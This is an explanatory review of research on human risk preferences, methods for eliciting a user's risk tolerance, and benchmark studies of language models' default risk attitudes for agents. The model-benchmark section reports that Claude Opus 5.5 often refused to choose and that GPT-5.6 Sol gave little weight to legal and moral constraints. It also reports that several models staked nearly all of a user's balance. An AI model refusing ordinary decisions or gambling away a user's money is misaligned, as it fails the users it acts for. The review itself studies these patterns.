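Economists long believed that poor farmers were very averse to risk, partly because of Hans Binswanger's experiments in India. In a 1980 paper, Binswanger reported results from 240 rural households. Participants chose one of eight options and then tossed a coin to determine their payoff. In one version, the safest option paid 50 rupees either way. Others paid 40 or 120 rupees, or 30 or 150, and the riskiest paid nothing or 200. The highest payoffs exceeded an unskilled labourer's monthly income.

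When the stakes were high, nearly all the villagers were moderately risk averse. Wealthier villagers were slightly less so, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that poverty itself makes people much more cautious, at least among villagers who were mostly poor by outside standards.

Vieider and colleagues object that Binswanger's list of gambles stops at risk neutrality. The two riskiest options, an even chance of 10 or 190 rupees and an even chance of 0 or 200, both average 100 rupees. People who liked risk couldn't show it because the list had no riskier gamble with a lower average, and anyone who chose at random would look risk averse. Random choices would also blur any link between wealth and risk tolerance. The objection is weaker against Binswanger's finding that people became more cautious as the stakes rose, because they chose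 from the same kind of list each time. An agent that learns a user's attitude to risk from $5 purchases may therefore misjudge what they want when a month's income is at stake.

In a 2014 review in *Science*, the economists Johannes Haushofer and Ernst Fehr argued that poverty causes stress and unhappiness, which may make people short-sighted and risk averse, and that the resulting decisions may keep them poor. The Ethiopian results are evidence against this as a general explanation for why farmers in poor countries are slow to adopt new technology, because the average farmer in the study was not risk averse. Vieider and colleagues accept that it may still hold for the poorest and most vulnerable households.

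Comparing countries doesn't show how a person's risk taking changes when they become poorer, though. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang tested this more directly in a 2016 paper by randomly assigning low-income Americans to take a survey shortly before or after payday. The groups had different amounts of cash, but the researchers found no difference in risk taking. Being short of cash for a few days is much milder than lasting poverty, so this result weakens Haushofer and Fehr's case without refuting it.

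Feeling poorer than other people may encourage risk-taking. In an experiment by Dietmar Fehr and Yannick Reichlin, people who saw themselves as relatively less wealthy took more risks in lotteries for real money. If that holds more widely, having less money could make a person more cautious, while feeling poorer than others could make the same person take more risks.

### Recessions, disasters and wars

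The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel studied whether living through bad economic times has a lasting effect on people's willingness to take financial risks. They used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 and calculated the stock returns each person had lived through, giving recent years more weight. People who had experienced low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who owned shares put less of their money into them.

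People of different ages have lived through different markets, so the two economists could separate the effect of experience from the effects of age and survey year. But they could not attribute the whole effect of experience to risk attitudes. People who had lived through worse markets also expected lower returns, which gave them a reason to avoid shares whatever their attitude to risk.

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales questioned clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The clients became substantially more risk averse. Changes in their wealth did not explain the increase, and the researchers suspected that fear caused it.

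Some studies find that natural disasters make people more risk tolerant, and others find the opposite. Chie Hanaoka, Hitoshi Shigeoka and Yasutora Watanabe compared survey answers from the same Japanese people before and after the 2011 earthquake. They found that men who had experienced stronger shaking became more risk tolerant and gambled more. The change in risk tolerance was about as large five years later. They found no such pattern among women.

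In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah found that people who had recently suffered a flood or earthquake took fewer risks in games for real money. These people also expected another disaster more than other people did, which could explain their caution without any change in their attitude to risk. A Japanese study has a stronger design because it follows the same individuals over time, but it found an increase in risk tolerance only among men, which makes it hard to draw a general rule about disasters.

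Studies of violent conflict have also produced mixed results. In Burundi, Maarten Voors and colleagues found that people exposed to violence were more willing to take risks. In Afghanistan, Michael Callen and colleagues asked some participants to recall a frightening experience before choosing between gambles. Among people who had been near violence, recalling the experience strengthened their preference for a certain payment over an uncertain one. Risk attitudes that change with what a person has just remembered are an unreliable guide for an agent that acts every day.

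The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch reviewed the evidence in 2018 and concluded that risk preferences are moderately stable. People who take more risks than others now will probably still do so in a few years, but major events, ageing and passing emotions can all shift their attitudes. A risk setting that suited a user when they signed up could be wrong after they lose their job or their home, and researchers can't reliably predict whether it will be too cautious or too risky.

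### Age and sex

Differences in risk tolerance by age are larger than most of those by income. Falk and colleagues' regression on the Global Preference Survey implies that a 70-year-old is about 0.58 standard deviations less willing to take risks than a 20-year-old of the same sex in the same country. That is more than the gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Risk taking falls with age in both richer and poorer countries. The size of the fall varies by country, and researchers in Basel and Berlin link this variation to poverty and inequality, according to PsyPost's *Study of 77 countries examines how hardship impacts risk taking* (2016).

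A survey taken in a single year can't show that ageing causes the differences in risk tolerance between age groups. Today's 70-year-olds also grew up in different conditions from today's 20-year-olds, and Malmendier and Nagel's results suggest that those conditions affect the risks people accept.

Falk and colleagues also found that women are on average less willing to take risks than men, by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. Women scored lower in 95% of countries. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen woman would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen man about 45% of the time. An agent that guessed people's risk attitudes from their sex would therefore be only slightly more accurate than one that ignored it.

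Even this modest difference depends on the measure. In the student experiments, l'Haridon and Vieider found that women differed from men mainly in responding less to changes in probability, and were only slightly more pessimistic about gains. Women who headed rural Ethiopian households were more risk averse than male heads, but a separate study of 347 Ethiopian couples found no significant difference between wives and husbands. Households headed by women are probably poorer and more exposed to misfortune, which may explain some of these women's caution.

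### Caution and boldness learned from hardship

Suppose an agent sees that a user with little money turns down almost every risk. The developer could treat this caution as the user's considered preference, or as an effect of poverty that the agent should correct for.

Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wants that people have fitted to bad circumstances. Jon Elster compared them with the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen warned that people who have long been deprived may learn to want little, so satisfying their wants doesn't show that they are doing well. On this view, an agent that copies a poor user's caution could help keep that user poor by passing up deals with an average gain of $40 that richer users' agents would take.

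The philosopher Serene Khader replies that many apparent cases of adaptation are sensible bargains made under bad conditions, and that outsiders are too quick to decide that poor people can't judge their own interests. The user with $600 who refuses the unknown seller, for example, has the same attitude to risk as the user with $10,000 who accepts, and has made no mistake. The prospect of many similar deals doesn't help the poorer user much either, because one early failure would leave them with $100, too little to risk another $500.

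There is good evidence that people's constraints can be mistaken for their preferences about risk. In northern Ghana, Dean Karlan and colleagues offered insurance against poor rainfall to randomly chosen farmers. Insured farmers invested more and made riskier choices about what to grow, so the danger of an uninsured loss had been holding them back. This doesn't mean someone should have pushed them to invest without insurance, because they would have given up their caution while still facing that danger.

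Hardship can also make it reasonable to take a risk. Suppose the user with $600 must pay $650 in rent on Friday or lose their home. They will certainly be short if they refuse the seller's deal, but accepting it gives them a 90% chance of ending up with $700. An agent that assumed poor users always need protection from risk would refuse the deal, and the user would lose their home.

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to do in their actual situation. For such users, this is more useful than asking what they would choose if they weren't poor, which leads to bad advice. They might well accept the seller's deal if they had $10,000, but that is no reason for them to accept it with $600.

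Railton's question supports caution that comes from having little to fall back on. It counts against caution based on an exaggerated estimate of the danger, as may have happened after the Indonesian disasters, and probably against an attitude that appears only when someone has just recalled a frightening event. It doesn't settle how to treat people whose experience has changed them permanently. Someone who lived through a market crash may give too much weight to the few decades they have seen, or they may understand what a large loss is like better than someone who has only read about it. More data on their choices won't show which is true, because the disagreement is about which influences a person should keep after reflecting.

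An agent can sometimes avoid the dispute by improving the deal. If it finds a payment method that would refund half of the $500 loss, the purchase becomes worth about $53 to the user with $600, who can then accept it with the same risk tolerance as before.

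## Finding out what risks a particular user accepts

Deferring to users works only if someone can find out what risks they accept. Researchers try to do this by offering people gambles, asking them to rate their own risk tolerance, looking at their past behavior, or learning from what they approve. These methods often disagree about the same person, and none is accurate enough for fine adjustments.

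### Ten choices between gambles

The best-known lottery test is in Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). People make ten choices between a safer option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is the same for both options, and it rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

| Choice | Chance of the higher payment | Average payment, A | Average payment, B |
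|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B. Anyone who stays with A for longer is giving up average winnings for certainty, so the number of safe choices measures their caution. Holt and Laury converted that number into a parameter, r, using the utility function

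u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

A risk-neutral person has an r of 0, and more cautious people have higher values. Six safe choices imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68. If r is 0.5, for example, utility is proportional to the square root of the payment. In choice 6, the average square root is 1.35 for A and 1.30 for B, so this person still takes A. In choice 7, the averages are 1.37 and 1.47, so they switch to B.

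The first 175 participants were students and staff at three American universities. The experimenters picked one of each person's ten choices at random and paid out the option that person had chosen. Participants also completed lists with payments 20 times as large, hypothetically, for cash, or both.

| Attitude (number of safe choices) | Small stakes, cash | 20 times larger, hypothetical | 20 times larger, cash |
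|---|---|---|---|
| Risk loving (0–3) | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| Risk neutral (4) | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| Risk averse (5–10) | 66% | 56% | 81% |

People were much more cautious when the large payments were real. Of the 93 people who made the large-stakes choices both hypothetically and for cash, 44 chose the safe option more often for cash, and only 7 chose it less often. They always made the hypothetical choices first, which might have affected the result, but Holt and Laury found the same pattern in a later experiment without order effects.

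If an agent asks its user about imaginary gambles during set-up, the user may underestimate how cautious they would be with real money. The agent would then take risks they don't want.

The list also leaves out losses. Someone who is risk neutral about gains but counts losses double would choose A four times, as a fully risk-neutral person would, but would refuse the unknown seller. Some people also find the task confusing. On the first list, 28 of 212 participants went back to A after choosing B, which no value of r can explain.

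Some tests need only one answer. In a German survey, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked people how much of an imagined €100,000 prize they would invest in an asset equally likely to double or halve in value. Each euro invested would return €1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person would invest everything. Answering this question is quicker than making ten choices, but the choice is still hypothetical.

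### Self-ratings and track records

Dohmen's team also asked roughly 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The ratings were a fairly reliable guide to their overall willingness. Questions about particular events are less dependable, because few people remember how early they reached the airport for each of their last ten flights, and some will give the answer that makes them look sensible.

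Records of a user's past choices don't depend on the user's memory. An investment agent could study its user's past trades, which involved real money and were the same kind of decision the agent will make. But records seldom show which options the user considered and rejected. Someone who has never bought from an unfamiliar shop may dislike the risk, or may never have seen a good offer from one.

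### How badly the methods agree

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 people. They estimated how closely different measures agreed and how reliable each one was, where reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

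| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Measures of different types had an average correlation of about 0.1 or less. Suppose a developer split users into a cautious half and a bold half, first by self-rating and then by a lottery task. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.1, the two methods would put a user in the same half about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

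Random error explains part of this. With reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, two measures of the same attitude could correlate at no more than √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. But the correlation of 0.1 is well below that limit, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, so the methods probably measure partly different things.

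Even self-ratings do rather poorly by the usual standards. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* (2025) cites thresholds of 0.5 for agreement between measures of the same thing and 0.8 for agreement when people repeat a test.

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people six behavioural tests. The results differed from test to test, both in how much risk people would accept and in which people were bolder than others. A developer therefore can't correct for the differences by adding a constant to the results of one test.

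Combining many measures gives better results. Renato Frey and colleagues gave 39 of them to the same volunteers and extracted a general factor, similar to the one in intelligence research. It captured 61% of the variance that their statistical model explained. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85 when 109 of the volunteers repeated the tests six months later. So people seem to have a fairly stable general attitude to risk, but few users would complete 39 tests to help an agent find it.

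### Money, health and other domains

A general attitude to risk leaves out a lot about which risks a person accepts. Frey's team also found separate factors for risks in health, finance, recreation, traffic and work, and another for impulsivity. The factor for choices between lotteries was separate from the one for finance, which is another reason to doubt that a lottery list shows how someone wants their money managed.

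Dohmen's team found correlations of about 0.5 between people's self-rated willingness to take risks in different areas, such as driving, health, careers and money. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who is bolder than most people in one area is also bolder than most in another about two-thirds of the time. An agent that had learned how much risk a user takes with investments could make a rough guess at how much they accept when travelling, but it would often be wrong.

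*General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) is a Swedish study that separated attitudes from behaviour. The researchers asked how attracted people were to risks in recreation, health, careers, finance, safety and social situations. They found that general risk preference was a poor predictor of how often people took risks.

Behaviour can also mislead an agent about what people want. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, frequency measures of smoking were the most reliable, at 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ethical risks. Many smokers would like to stop, but an agent that learned from their purchases would predict those purchases very accurately and keep ordering cigarettes.

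### Sorting users into a few classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues concluded in 2024 that self-reports and track records are better guides to a user's risk tolerance than choices between lotteries. They suggested starting with the 0-to-10 question and sorting users into five classes. For an international flight, the agent would plan for users who answered 0 or 1 to reach the airport six hours early, those who answered 4 to 6 three hours early, and those who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. The agent could then adjust within each area of life, without applying what it learned about flights to investments or health.

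The later reliability figures support using broad classes. Suppose a user's self-rating is one standard deviation above average. With a reliability of 0.61, the best estimate of their lasting attitude is

0.61 × 1 = 0.61 standard deviations above average

and the 95% range runs from about 0.35 below average to 1.57 above. A developer who offered this user setting 73 out of 100 would be pretending to know more than the answer can show.

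Self-reports and track records are both more reliable than lottery tasks, but they agree only weakly with each other. A developer who has both still has to decide which to follow when they conflict.

### What people let agents do unasked

In two recent studies, researchers asked people about agents directly. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 203 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular pieces of their data with particular tools. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no that applied only once.

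The answers depended heavily on the context. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but 22.2% of those about finance. They chose "never share" for 2.9% of entertainment requests and 16.9% of finance requests. Even within travel, people were much more willing to give an agent standing access to their calendar than to their cloud storage, where it would find passport scans.

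Some participants were much more consistent across domains than others. About 46% allowed a similar share of requests in every domain, but one participant usually allowed requests for smart-home and health data and tended to refuse those about finance and shopping. Participants disagreed most over sensitive items such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, and least over music listening history.

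The assistant's mistakes also affected participants' willingness to share data. When it asked for data it didn't need, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. A user's willingness to let an agent act therefore depends partly on how they judge that agent, and may change when the developer releases a better or worse one.

Sharing data is only one kind of risk, and those requests were imaginary. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied people who already use agents at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. For deletion, 69.2%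 were less likely to allow it, and 23.4% would never allow it.

Many of them had grown tired of being asked. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of working to a three-hour deadline, "I'm not going to read anything." Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests.

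Neither study can show what ordinary users around the world want. Wu and colleagues recruited only in the United States. Salerno and colleagues studied only software practitioners, who know how to restore a deleted file. Their interviewees worked in Sweden, Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia, and more than half of their survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The most risk-tolerant countries in the Global Preference Survey are in Africa and the Middle East, and neither study reports results for any of them. Neither team asked how people with little money want an agent to spend it.

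### Predicting a user's decisions

Wu and colleagues also built a system to predict people's permission decisions. It combined a language model, which saw the user's background and earlier decisions, with a method that matched the user with others who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions from the user and 77.7% with decisions on one to four previous queries.

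These figures are less impressive than they look. About 69% of the decisions in the data were approvals, so a program that approved everything would have beaten the system when the system had no history. The team also tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, but more than half of participants' answers applied only once. Those one-time answers probably cover the cases where an agent most needs help.

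Errors were also especially common for payment details, where accuracy was 59.1%, and for the participant who treated health and finance so differently, where it was 49.0%. When the system made only its most confident predictions, 94.4% were correct, but these covered just a quarter of requests, so the agent would have to ask the user about the rest.

Predicting people's answers without seeing their past decisions is harder still. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models information about 1,000 real people and had the models predict how those people would answer questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, compared with a little over 20% for random guessing. People's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best predictor of their answers, and people with a lot of experience of AI were the hardest to predict.

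Models can learn something about a user from a few decisions, at least about privacy. There is much less evidence that they can infer how much financial risk someone accepts. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggested that an agent might notice if a user often asked about worst cases, but they knew of no research on how risk attitudes appear in ordinary language.

### When an approval is only a habit

Approvals are convenient to learn from because users supply them as they work. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that software shouldn't treat them as stable preferences.

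A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose half of users are bold and half are cautious. When they read a risky request, bold users approve it 90% of the time and cautious users 30%. If everyone reads every request, a single approval makes it three times as likely that the user is bold as that they are cautious. Now suppose that 80% of users in each group approve everything without reading. The chance of seeing forty approvals in a row is

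bold: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.803

cautious: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3⁴⁰ ≈ 0.800

Forty approvals now give almost no evidence about how cautious the user is. A refusal still makes it seven times as likely that the user is cautious, just as it would if everyone read the requests, because only people who read them ever refuse. An agent that learns from its user's responses should therefore give refusals far more weight than approvals.

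An approval may not reflect a user's considered preference, even if they thought carefully about the request, because they may have misunderstood it. Wu and colleagues deliberately included unnecessary data in a quarter of their permission questions. When participants wrongly believed that the data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote beforehand stopped fewer actions that went too far than one-by-one approval or review by a model did. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask.

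But some habitual approval is reasonable. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage. They had considered the risk once and decided that individual requests weren't worth reading. That preference applies to the sandbox, and an agent shouldn't extend it to the user's bank account.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were with a trade, but the answer may depend too much on luck. A user who knowingly accepted a 10% chance of losing $500 will be unhappy if they lose the money, and one who never understood the risk may be delighted to have saved $100. It would be more informative to explain the odds and ask, before the user knows whether the goods will arrive, if they would make the same choice again.

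## The risk attitudes AI models show when nobody sets them

An agent that knows nothing about its user's attitude to risk must still decide whether to buy. Its choice depends largely on the language model that runs it, and every model has a default attitude to risk, whether or not its developer chose one. Many older models were cautious. Several of the newest choose almost entirely by expected value, though Anthropic's recent Opus models are more cautious.

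### From caution to expected value

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure 5 to 15 game tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Each model faced every choice 50 times. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, well below its expected value of 10. GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The team counts 9.49 as perfectly risk neutral, presumably because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens and a risk-neutral model switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10.

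GPT-5.6 Sol treated most scenarios as arithmetic problems, giving surprisingly little weight to what the payoff was or to legal and moral constraints on the options. An agent that worked this way would buy from the unknown seller whether its user had $600 or $10,000.

Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse and responded more to context. Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models are heading for one of two extremes, refusing too much or considering only the average outcome. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that a highly capable model need not be risk neutral.

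Opus 5's risk attitude was also less stable. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when the same question was repeated, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Showing all the choices together instead of one at a time moved Opus 5's answer by about 1.5 tokens and left the other three unchanged.

Some recent tests find risk neutrality, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models tested were risk averse, by amounts that varied with the company that made them. The models chose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%. They had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text they produce, so they could not work anything out first. That may explain much of the disagreement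 between the tests. The models' preferences also shifted when an option moved to a different place in the list, but this mattered only when two options were nearly equal in value.

Apparent caution can vanish when the arithmetic gets easier. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is infinite:

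½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

People usually offer only a small sum to play, and most of the models did too, with a median offer of $10 in one set of runs. When the game was then limited to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21, 26 of the 28 models switched to offering $21. The shorter game is never better than the original, so a buyer with a consistent attitude to risk would not pay more for it.

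When the prompt gave the player a starting balance of $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models offered nearly all of it. An agent that did this with a user's savings would be ignoring the user's risk capacity.

### Separating belief from decision

All of those tests gave the model the odds, but an agent running an errand has to estimate them. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) designed three tasks to separate a model's estimate of the danger from its caution in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*.

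In the first task, the models flew a simulated drone through hidden winds. In the second, they decided how urgently a patient needed care, and in the third they divided money between three assets. Each time, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the team sorted its decision into one of five categories from most cautious to boldest. A fitted curve then gave the decision to expect at each danger rating, and the average height of that curve was the model's score:

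risk attitude = average expected decision (1 to 5) across all danger ratings from 0 to 100

Two models may both rate a market's danger at 70 and still invest differently. The score is meant to capture that difference.

| Place | Drone | Triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most cautious) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
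| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 (boldest) | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

Apart from Grok 4, the models came in the same order in all three tasks. Dropping a model after seeing the results makes agreement more likely, but not enough to explain this much agreement. If the orders were random, five models would come in the same order in all three tasks once in 14,400 times. Even if any one of the six models could be dropped, the chance would be at most 1 in 2,400.

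Of the six models, Grok 4 took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two. A developer who had tested it only on investments would have badly misjudged how it flies a drone. Grok 4 was also less consistent than the other models. At similar danger ratings in the triage task, it made its most common choice 66% of the time, while the other five did so at least 91% of the time.

The drone task is the weakest of the three because the models rated the danger after the flight, from a summary that included their collisions. A reckless flight could therefore raise the rating.

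Sun and colleagues also gave the tasks to 100 people, who ranged from very cautious to very bold. The six models fell in a narrow band near the human average. Some of that contrast comes from comparing only six models with 100 people. On average, six random draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations and a hundred span about 5, so the models would look bunched together even if they varied as much as people do. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, which may have made their scores noisier and spread them out further. But if the narrow band is real, a very cautious or very bold user can't get a suitable agent just by switching to another company's model.

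### Six models at a poker table

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em. Their main measure was participation, the share of hands in which a model voluntarily bet before any shared cards appeared. When six copies of the same model played each other for 3,000 hands, participation ranged from about 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious model, to about 45% for GPT-5.4, the boldest.

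The team then seated the six models at one table. GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini became more cautious, while the other four did not change significantly. Separately, with copies of one model at each table, the team raised the compulsory opening bet, or big blind, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while players still started with 1,000 chips.

| Model | Hands won at mixed tables | Change in participation per step up in stakes | Change in raising per step up in stakes |
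|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | −2.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.2% | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 18.7% | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.9% | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12.1% | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Claude, MiMo and DeepSeek pulled back the most as the stakes rose. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini barely changed. In another experiment, the team cut one player's chips to 500 or 100 without changing anyone else's. Most models became more cautious with fewer chips, which is roughly appropriate given their lower risk capacity, but Gemini again played much as before.

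GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of hands, but a player can win many small pots and still lose money. The reported rates imply that GPT-5.4 entered about 53 of every 100 hands and lost at least 22 of those it entered. Rong and colleagues report how much each model won in its winning hands but not how much it lost in the others, so the results don't show that bold play made money.

Poker shows that models differ in consistent ways, because it produces thousands of comparable decisions, but it is a poor guide to how much risk a model would take on an errand. A bold player can win with bad cards by getting the others to fold, but boldness won't make a dishonest seller send the goods. Folding also loses chips, whereas an agent that declines a purchase usually gives up only the possible saving. If the small blind was half the big one at the highest stakes, as it was at the lowest, a player who folded every hand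 there would lose about 300 of their 1,000 chips every six hands.

Participation also reflects skill as well as risk attitude, since a model may enter too many hands because it overrates its cards. The prompt described the exercise as a research task with no real money at stake, whereas a shopping agent should assume that the money is real.

The rankings agree only in part with those of Sun and colleagues. OpenAI's model was the most risk-tolerant, or close to it, in both studies. Gemini was in the middle of one ranking and the most cautious in the other. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), a questionnaire study, rated GPT as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. The model versions differ between studies, so a developer can infer fairly little about the risk attitude of a company's next model from the company's name.

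### Languages and nationalities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and o1-mini, two old OpenAI models released in 2024, with people who had chosen between gambles in surveys in four cities. For each respondent, the team gave the model that person's age, sex, education, income and city, and told it to answer as them. The table gives the average r, the parameter from Holt and Laury's test that is 0 for a risk-neutral person and higher for more cautious people.

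| City (number of people) | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (64) | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong (997) | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka (101) | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing (145) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models were more risk averse than the people in every case except o1-mini in Hong Kong, sometimes by a wide margin. One gamble in the Sydney survey offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which averages 10.25. Someone with the Sydney respondents' average r would value it at about 7.3, someone with o1-mini's r at about 5.6, and someone with GPT-4o's r at about 1.7.

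Song and colleagues repeated the Hong Kong and Nanjing tests in Chinese. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 to 0.95. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's original payments, so these figures can be converted into safe choices out of ten. A person with the respondents' average attitude would make four safe choices, GPT-4o in English five and GPT-4o in Chinese seven. The other changes were much smaller, but in all four comparisons the models' answers were further from the respondents' in Chinese than in English, even though most of the respondents had answered in Chinese. The team suspects this is because the models learned mostly from English text, which is plausible but untested.

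The models were role-playing other people, so the results measure how cautious they portrayed those people to be, which may differ from the models' own default. The models also had instructions to compare the options' expected values, which the human respondents may not have done.

Newer tests by nationality have also relied on impersonation, including the study mentioned earlier in which eight models predicted Global Preference Survey answers with modest success. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) comes closer to an agent's ordinary work. It tested how much money six models would accept for an inconvenience to the user, with offers from €0.10 to €1,000. Switching the prompt from English to another language changed the answers more than any other alteration, and the changes did not clearly follow the cost of living where the language is spoken.

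It is an open question whether a bilingual user of a 2026 model gets a bolder agent by writing in English, because Sun's, Rong's and Mikaelson's teams did not set out to compare languages. A model that calculates expected value should give the same answer in any language, so the difference between languages may have shrunk for GPT-5.6. There is less reason to expect this of Opus 5, because its answers changed with the layout of the question.

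### Where the attitude comes from

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage could affect its attitude to risk. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that includes advice to be careful, stories about gamblers and textbooks that calculate expected values. Developers then train it on human ratings of its answers. If raters like warnings and hedges, the model will produce more of them. Safety training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and it may then turn down ordinary gambles too. Training on mathematical problems may teach it to treat a risky choice as a calculation with one correct answer.

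The best way to separate these causes is to compare versions of one model that differ in a single training stage. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) did this with an early model from the French company Mistral. Before any further training, most of the model's answers were risk loving. Training it to be harmless made its answers overwhelmingly risk neutral, and training it to be honest produced a mixture of neutral and averse answers. Only the version trained to be harmless, helpful and honest became much more risk averse, so the combined training seems to produce caution.

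However, a model fresh from pretraining continues text and is bad at answering questions, so some of those "risk-loving" answers may have been closer to random.

Huang and colleagues compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. After tuning, the amount the models offered to pay to play the St. Petersburg game and its variants fell in 25 of 48 comparisons, stayed the same in 18 and rose in 5. This supports the idea that later training adds caution, but instruction tuning uses many kinds of examples, and the comparison doesn't show which kind is responsible.

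Reasoning has the opposite effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models with and without "thinking", the text a model writes to itself before it answers. Thinking brought the models' choices closer to maximising expected value. A small Qwen model that they studied closely switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum, and it showed little loss aversion.

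The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, so a model that looks risk neutral in tests with stated odds may still be cautious about the unknown seller.

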